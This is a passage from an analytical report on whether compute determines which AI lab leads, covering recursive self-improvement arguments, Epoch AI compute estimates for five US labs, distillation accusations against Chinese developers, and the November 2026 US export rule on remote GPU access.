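This is much more pessimistic than the comparison of 9 with 15 percent, which implies that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Most of the difference could come from how much AI speeds up research. If everything else in that calibration is right, Naam's range implies that AI had raised research effort only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold, rather than fourfold. That could be right for mid-2026, since people generally overestimate how much AI helps them.

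The economist and blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reduces Naam's case to four arguments. One is that AI could so far automate only short pieces of research. This was true when Naam wrote, but between March and October, OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours. A better version of the objection is that choosing a research direction takes months of work that is hard to divide into short tasks.

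Naam also expected each increase in capability to speed up research by less than the one before. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues suspect the reverse has been true so far, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This is a fair point about early models that were almost useless for research, but it is weak evidence of what happens once agents do most of the research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

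He also argues that, because of diminishing returns, faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that, although AI progress had accelerated, each unit of it took more research spending than the last. Their model suggested that ideas were probably getting harder to find.

Naam's strongest argument against a software explosion may be that each improvement costs more than the last. If so, compute matters more, because a lab could stay ahead only by continuing to outspend its rivals. It would lose its lead if its money ran out or a richer rival outspent it.

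Finally, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's study of Anthropic, published six weeks later, found an acceleration that was hard to see without the company's unreleased models. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, though he finds the overall conclusion unsurprising.

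Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious. He says that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and that Anthropic was about to sell shares when the report came out. These are reasons for caution, but METR's estimate is still strong evidence against the claim that nothing had changed. It is much weaker evidence against Naam's main conclusion, because a loop below 1 would produce a pace that doubles once and then stays there.

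Naam admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Even if he is right about the self-improvement loop, he has ruled out only one way for a lead to become permanent. The slower routes RAND describes, through customers and investment, don't depend on AI doing research.

### AI research and the rest of the economy

AI could also start improving faster at research without doing so at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. A lab's models could become very good at making training runs more efficient while improving much more slowly at managing a project or advising a client.

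The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a passage that Smith quotes, gives a reason to expect the narrow kind to come quickly. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He argues that a computer can check the answer in both fields, so a model can practise thousands of times. He adds that today's models already work at about ten times human speed.

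The comparison works well for tasks whose results take seconds to check, such as making a program run faster. It is weaker for new training methods that a lab can test only in a large model, because a thousand rounds of practice would require a thousand expensive runs. The benchmarks METR used to measure Anthropic's acceleration also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. The best evidence of faster progress so far therefore comes from the kind of work where a narrow acceleration would appear first.

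In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Executives may not notice gradual changes, and these answers probably don't reflect the latest models.

A lead would be less secure if self-improvement sped up progress only in a narrow set of skills, such as AI research. Customers pay mostly for broad capabilities, so a lab with the best research agents might not earn enough to buy more chips than its rivals. Coding is an important exception because it both improves a lab's research and sells well.

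A lead that is at first confined to research may not stay there for long. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow agents could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while people use it. A lab with such an algorithm could improve quickly at work that is hard to check, and its lead might then spread to everything it sells.

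## How much compute each lab has, and whether it predicts rank

If compute decides who leads, labs with more chips should already tend to have better models, even while people still do much of the research. Labs disclose little about their chips, so anyone checking this has to work with estimates. The most careful ones come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers the five American labs that probably have the most compute. They include everything a lab can use for research, training and serving customers. The figures below are in millions of H100-equivalents, and those for 2024 come from Epoch AI's documentation:

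| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The order is less certain than it looks in the table. If the errors in the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind are unrelated, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. The chance that Meta's lab had more than Anthropic is about one in three. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much clearer, and Epoch AI considers it almost certain.

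Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs together had about 38 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone about 11 percent. These shares are based on an estimated total of about 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, which assumes that new chips take three months to install. The rest went to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, running freely downloadable models, generating images, and doing work in biology and robotics.

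The labs' share of the world's compute is growing, because OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 percent and both quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. For now a lab can expand by outbidding advertisers and smaller developers, but eventually it would have to take chips from another frontier lab or wait for factories to make more.

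### Where the estimates come from

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have published its total power capacity over several years. To convert that power into compute, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia sold in each year. As a check, it also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million, very close to the main estimate.

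Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic mainly on OpenAI's April memo to investors, which gives a figure of 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that about half of this power fed Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that the rest fed Nvidia and Google chips, which deliver about 977. Multiplying the average of about 865 by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

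Epoch AI's estimate is based on OpenAI's, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI also had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, so the true figure could be higher. But Anthropic's spending suggests it was lower. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, or 42 percent of OpenAI's bill, while the estimated 1.4 gigawatts would be 74 percent of OpenAI's power. The spending and power figures could both be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent.

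The physical evidence favours a figure above one million. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. A site in Mississippi probably supplied up to 200,000 more, and Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

The estimates for Google and Meta depend on how each company divides its chips, which neither discloses in detail. For Google, the calculation runs as follows:

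- Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.
- About 69 percent were installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million.
- Half of those served Google's cloud business. DeepMind's models used perhaps 35 percent of that half, mostly to answer business customers' requests.
- DeepMind used perhaps 57 percent of the other half, for research and for consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot.
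- DeepMind's share of the total is therefore about 46 percent, or 1.58 million.

Google has disclosed the even split between its cloud business and everything else, but the two DeepMind percentages are largely guesswork. The estimate for Meta is too. Epoch AI assigns Meta's AI lab about half of the 1.72 million H100-equivalents the company had running, with a range from a third to four fifths, and adds a small amount of rented capacity.

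SpaceXAI's figure is the most reliable, because nearly all its chips were in the two Colossus data centres near Memphis, and SpaceX has disclosed a good deal about both.

### Owning, renting and using

Ranking labs by the chips their companies own would give a very different list. Epoch AI's ownership data show that a few large technology companies own most of the world's AI chips. Google owns the most, about a quarter. Yet OpenAI, which rents its chips, probably had slightly more compute available than DeepMind, because Google also uses its chips for advertising and for cloud customers, including Anthropic.

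Even the compute a lab "used" is ambiguous when a cloud company runs the lab's model for its own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Claude, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. They made up roughly a tenth of its compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI leaves them out, although they could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total. Including them would give OpenAI as many as 2.2 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic would then have a little over half as much compute as OpenAI instead of two thirds. Leaving them out is better for judging research, because OpenAI couldn't use Microsoft's chips for that.

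### OpenAI's forecast and what happened next

According to taekim, OpenAI predicted in the April memo that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI said it had already identified more than 8 gigawatts and was planning for 30 by 2030.

Anthropic's capacity then grew much faster than OpenAI had predicted. In May it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, some 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to nearly a quarter of the compute it was using at the end of 2025. The Indiana campus added about 200,000 more in the first half of the year. By October, the construction newsletter Measured AI was projecting 5 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*). The first two figures are well above the top of the range OpenAI had predicted.

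These figures are projections, and Measured AI and OpenAI may count gigawatts differently, for example by using either a site's total power or only the power that reaches its computing equipment. One new site for Anthropic in Louisiana draws 330 megawatts in total, of which 245 reach the computing equipment. Still, the forecasts from other analysts that Epoch AI cited in May also put Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

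Anthropic's spending on compute has also moved closer to OpenAI's. In November, Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and found that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was therefore about 80 percent of OpenAI's planned quarterly average, up from 42 percent of OpenAI's spending in 2025.

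That comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI's spending was probably above its yearly average by the third quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) notes that Anthropic pays more for capacity it buys at short notice, so the same spending buys it less compute. The two companies' contracts for future capacity are also close in value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts about $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic, including optional amounts that they may never use.

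OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic has therefore probably narrowed since April, when OpenAI told investors that it was widening. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, and the lead could grow again if OpenAI gets anywhere near 30 gigawatts.

### Compute rank beside model rank

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient way to compare the labs' models, but a gap of a point or two on it means little. Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody tests it again. Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks. And the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a lab might have a stronger model it hasn't released.

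The table sets each lab's position on the index beside its rank by estimated compute:

| Lab | Compute rank, end of 2024 | Compute rank, end of 2025 | Index, June 2026 | Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | Second (GPT-5.5 Pro, 160) | Roughly tied for first (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 2 | Below the top two | Below the top two |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | First (Claude Fable 5, 161) | Roughly tied for first (Claude Fable 5.2, 174) |
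| Meta | 3 | 4 | Below the top two | Below the top two |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 | Below the top two | Below the top two |

The news site ProPakistani reported the June scores and noted that Anthropic had last led the index in June 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later took the record with a score of 169, and Epoch AI announced on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it. A week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable. A separate ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put Astra second to Fable.

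OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best models in 2026. If compute alone determined rank, the top two would have been OpenAI and DeepMind.

### Anthropic near the top with less

Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, up from just over half at the end of 2024. Its success counts against the idea that the lab with the most compute must lead. But the gap was small enough that compute could matter a great deal without deciding which lab ranked higher.

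If research speed scales with compute raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.51 as Parrack's figures imply, a lab with two thirds of its rival's compute does research about 82 percent as fast. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index was rising by about 14 points a year, so the slower lab would fall behind by two or three points a year. One good idea, or a release two months earlier, could make up the difference.

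The gap in research compute may have been smaller still. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving its roughly one billion users. Anthropic has far fewer users. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that serving them took less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If that share was the same at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have had about 800,000 H100-equivalents for research and OpenAI about 870,000. A lab with 10 percent less research compute would be only about 5 percent slower.

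This explanation fits earlier years less well. OpenAI reportedly spent about $23 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and 2025 combined, and Anthropic about $9 billion, or 40 percent as much. Even if two thirds of Anthropic's spending and half of OpenAI's went to research, Anthropic's research spending would have been only a little more than half of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips may have made up part of the difference. Anthropic probably also got more out of its compute, through better choices about what to train or luck with a few important ideas.

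### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google's rank is at least as hard to explain. It owns more AI chips than anyone else, and because it designs its own and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, it may get computing power for less than half of what OpenAI pays. DeepMind may have had the most compute of any lab, yet Google's models were behind the top two on the index in both June and November. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, which it would be less likely to do if it thought that compute decides the race and that DeepMind could use those chips equally well. But Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic, so unlike most companies, it gains when a rival succeeds.

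Meta has had a lot of compute for years without producing a leading model. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, with about twice the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Later that year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its next models. It used 32,000 H100s to train the largest, Llama 4 Behemoth, and never released it. At the end of 2024 Meta's AI lab probably had slightly more compute than Anthropic, whose models were much better.

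Meta replaced much of its AI team in 2025. It created Meta Superintelligence Labs, offered researchers very high salaries and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised recruits more compute per researcher than any other lab. This spending on people suggests that Meta did not think a shortage of chips was its main problem.

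The new team's models may be catching up on some tasks. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test in which agents prepare tax work from clients' records, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 4.8 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 3.2 percent. Three Claude models scored higher, the best at 10.8 percent. With scores this low, a few lucky attempts could change the order, and one narrow test is weak evidence of Meta's overall position.

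SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five labs at the end of 2025, and its models are also weak, which is what we would expect if compute decides who leads. The company is famous for building quickly. It had 100,000 Nvidia chips running at Colossus 1 by September 2024 and roughly doubled that by the following February, but other labs were expanding as well. International Business Times UK reported that Elon Musk said in November 2026 that his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

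SpaceX's decisions fit that belief less well. By mid-2026 its two sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and renting out Colossus 1 left roughly 1.1 million for its own lab. Anthropic had about that much at the end of 2025, six months before it took the lead on the index. SpaceX then agreed to rent Google another 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, starting in October. It was supplying two direct competitors while its own models were behind.

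Someone who believed that the lab with the most chips would win permanently should have been very reluctant to rent out chips. Musk may have thought that his researchers couldn't yet make good use of so many, or that the rent was worth more than a slightly better Grok. The money was significant, since SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit as a public company, according to Parekh's later newsletter on the results.

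Either side can end SpaceX's two compute agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. Musk has predicted that Grok 5 will pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. If it does, SpaceX may want its chips back, and Anthropic could lose a considerable part of its compute before the data centres it has ordered are ready.

### What five labs can show

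All the recent leaders have had a lot of compute. Of the hundreds of AI developers worldwide, the two that led the index in 2026 each used roughly 7 percent or more of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Developers with much less, including the best Chinese ones, have stayed some months behind. This pattern supports the claim that a lab needs a lot of compute to lead, although it could partly arise because investors fund labs that already look promising.

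The evidence about order within the group is much weaker. If compute had no effect on which of the five labs did best, the two leading labs would still both come from the top three by compute 30 percent of the time, because 3 of the 10 possible pairs do. The five also don't differ very much in compute. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which with a λ of 0.51 would make its research about 1.7 times as fast. Differences in talent, data and management could easily hide an effect of that size between neighbours in the ranking.

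When a lab got its compute also matters. A model released in November 2026 depends on experiments from the year before, which built on what the lab had learned from earlier models. Compute that a lab used in 2024 may have contributed more to its current position than chips it switched on last month. This makes SpaceX's record look better, because more than half of its mid-2026 compute was less than a year old and may not have contributed to a released model yet. A similar argument could apply to Meta's new lab. Anthropic's record looks more impressive, because it was furthest behind OpenAI in compute in the earlier years.

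Success also brings a lab more compute. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that annualized revenue had reached $65 billion at Anthropic and more than $40 billion at OpenAI by the end of July. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised to equip Anthropic, much of it before the company's sales rose sharply. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped.

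So a lab may have more compute partly because its models are good. One way to separate this from the effect of compute on models is to look at labs that got their chips for some other reason. Meta and Google could pay for theirs with advertising revenue, and SpaceXAI could draw on Musk's fortune and his other companies. None of the three had to sell a leading model first, and none had one in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to persuade customers and investors that their models were worth backing, held the top two places. Five companies are too few to prove much, but one would expect this pattern if a good part of the link between compute and rank came from successful labs getting more chips.

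The two rankings probably do match more closely as AI takes over research. Anthropic was fourth in compute at the end of 2024 and third a year later, and by late 2026 its capacity may have been close to OpenAI's. But the same problem affects this test. The match improved mostly because Anthropic bought chips after its models had succeeded. It would be better evidence if a lab with no earlier success to attract the money greatly increased its compute and then rose to the top of the index. SpaceXAI and Meta are the labs most likely to do this.

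## How developers with less compute stay close

Chinese developers are the best test of how far a lab can get with few chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that rate, a Chinese lab relying only on its own research would fall nearly six months further behind every year. The measured gap has grown much more slowly, so Chinese labs are probably getting outside help.

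### How large the two gaps are

The ratio of American to Chinese compute may have widened. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, or about 6.4 to 1, though the two estimates may not count the same things. Small developers face a much larger gap. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined.

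*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab. A rough calculation supports this. If America has 77 percent of the world's AI compute, and that is nine times China's share, China has about 8.6 percent. OpenAI alone used about 11 percent at the end of 2025, so a single lab with all of China's compute would have nearly four fifths as much as OpenAI. But other Chinese companies would have no chips left, even to serve customers. CSIS also expects concentration to become less effective, because training a single frontier model may take millions of GPUs by 2030.

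The gap in capability is easiest to measure with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the best ones are Chinese, although Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones, or about 7 points on its index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published on June 1, reported an average gap of four months, or 8 points, since January.

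The lag looks shorter in months than in points because the best score rises in jumps. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. Within days of K2.6's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was almost 8 points ahead of it. At its usual pace of 14 points a year, the best score would take nearly seven months to rise 8 points.

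The newest measurements each cover a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and computer security in October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly in September. These figures do not prove that the overall gap has grown, since open-weight models may always have been weaker at such tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on a different index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it.

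The followers got this close with very little training compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, in trillions of trillions of operations:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

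Moonshot trained K2.5 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. It had nearly six months longer to find better methods, which would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. K2.5 also scored two points lower than GPT-5, which accounts for perhaps another factor of 1.3, based on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. A factor of about five remains unexplained. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, so the unexplained factor could easily be three or eight.

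### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the most likely explanation for a good part of how developers with less compute stay close to the leaders. A lab collects questions from its users or generates them with a program. It sends them to a rival's stronger model, discards any answers that fail a check, and trains its own model on the rest. The rival has already paid for the expensive part, which was building a model that could produce good answers.

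Distillation uses little text by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. At roughly 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), those examples total about 4 billion tokens. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on followers, estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Ho looked for evidence of how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. Ho guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap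 several times smaller but does not close it, though he calls this guess weak.

Distillation transfers narrow skills better than broad knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97 percent on a mathematics test called MATH and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 94 and 62 percent. One with 1.5 billion scored 84 percent on MATH but only 34 percent on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give 25. A follower can therefore look closer to the leader on a few well-known tests than it is in general use.

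Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build practice tasks and find the chips to run them. And the leader can make copying harder. OpenAI, for example, hides most of the reasoning its models do before they answer, partly so that competitors cannot train on it.

### Accusations and answers

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a huge scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a normal technique, which it and other labs use on their own models, but says the three Chinese labs broke its terms of service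 and its ban on use from China.

Anthropic then told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. That is fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, or roughly 12 to 20 a day over two or three months, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary customer's use.

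In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Fable took the lead on Epoch AI's index in June and Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July, so even if Kratsios is right, Fable's answers probably affected only the last stages of K3's training.

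Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, of passing their own users' data to Claude to get training material. The article also included a reply from China's Commerce Ministry to American officials' earlier accusations of industrial-scale distillation, which the ministry says have no basis in fact or law.

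Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, and outsiders cannot check its account records. Some independent evidence comes from researchers who compared how often models use unusual words and phrases. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Ho is unsure how strong this evidence is, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek.

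The best evidence that distillation matters comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). Those safeguards would not delay a company that did not depend on American models. However, the source is anonymous, and a model of about 3 trillion parameters could be late for many other reasons.

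### Copied methods, new ideas and hired staff

Followers can also copy a leader's methods, and sometimes they only need to know that something works. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of seeing its results and before DeepMind published the details. The team's version used roughly half the compute and scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs had reasoning models of their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of o1's training compute for R1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

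Copying takes time, however. The follower has to work out which details matter and then needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps advancing. The follower also has to do a lot of its own research. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they can't get all the answers from published papers and gossip.

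The leading developers also copy from those with less compute. Open-weight developers usually publish their methods, so OpenAI or Anthropic can adopt a Chinese lab's best idea within weeks and run it on many more chips. DeepSeek, for example, published a way to compress the data a model stores about the text it is processing, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and compares several answers to the same question. Both methods saved DeepSeek compute, but its rivals could use them too.

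A shortage of chips may still push a lab to try ideas that a lab with more chips would not. A failed experiment in a large training run is extremely expensive, so the leaders have some reason to stick with what works. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai reduced the model size it needed by a factor of roughly three when it could not easily build anything larger.

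But Ho points out that the biggest advances, including reasoning models and modern language models built on the Transformer, came from OpenAI and Google. Some of those ideas also save more compute at larger scales, which helps the leaders most. He sees no reason to expect labs with little compute to find new ideas faster, and thinks they are more likely to be slower.

Hiring seems to favour the leaders as well. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A researcher who leaves a leading lab for a follower can save the follower months of failed experiments, but their knowledge of the old lab's methods soon goes out of date. Meta used its money to hire a new team quickly, but its models were still behind the leaders' in late 2026.

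### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Whitfill doubts that self-improvement is enough to win because of a more ambitious kind of copying, in which a rival uses the leader's model to build the next one. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival then uses GPT-8 in its own research to build GPT-9. The rival has avoided the cost of developing GPT-7 and GPT-8, and it takes the lead if it finishes GPT-9 before OpenAI does.

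The rival could pay for GPT-8. Its research agents would then run on chips that OpenAI provides, saving the rival both inference compute and development costs. OpenAI could forbid this in its terms of service, but an agent fixing a rival lab's training code looks much like an agent fixing any other company's software. The rival could also steal GPT-8's parameters and run the model itself. Parrack says labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government.

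Even so, copying a model only removes the leader's head start. The rival still has to test ideas and train GPT-9 on its own chips. Suppose both labs start work with GPT-8 on the same day, and OpenAI needs six months to finish GPT-9. If OpenAI has 3.5 times the compute, and so does research 1.9 times as fast, the rival needs about 11 months and finishes five months later, whereas with equal compute they would finish together. Fast followers are therefore a much bigger threat to a leader when they are companies like Google or Meta than when they are start-ups like Moonshot.

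The usual reply is that a leader would not sell GPT-8 at all. It could use the model internally and offer customers a weaker version, a model good at only a few things, or finished products such as software or drug designs. It could also limit how much each customer uses. Such limits would do little to prevent distillation, which needs only a dozen or so questions a day from each of many accounts, but they would seriously hinder a rival that wanted to run a hundred thousand research agents.

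A lab that holds back its best model loses revenue that would pay for its next data centre. Holding back also works only if every lab near the front does it. If OpenAI withheld GPT-8 while Anthropic sold something equally good, OpenAI would lose customers and the follower would learn from Anthropic's model. Anthropic gave Mythos to only a few partners in the spring of 2026, but by the summer it had released Fable, which led Epoch AI's index. As long as two or three labs compete for the same customers, followers will probably have access to a model close to the best.

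### Export controls before and after November 2026

America has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier anyway, but the controls had a large loophole that weakens this as evidence that chips don't matter much. A Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in another country. Ho suspects that the overall difference in compute changed little during this period, and that the difference in capability stayed similar for that reason.

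Moonshot's behaviour suggests that it found compute very valuable. In July it paused new subscriptions because it lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that it was also looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips that month for a much larger successor. In early November it was trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

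The US Commerce Department moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. The law firm guide Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

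- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Linked data centres count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across a provider's connected sites.
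- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The threshold is very low. It equals about 760 H100s, or roughly four racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The threshold is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100, that is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

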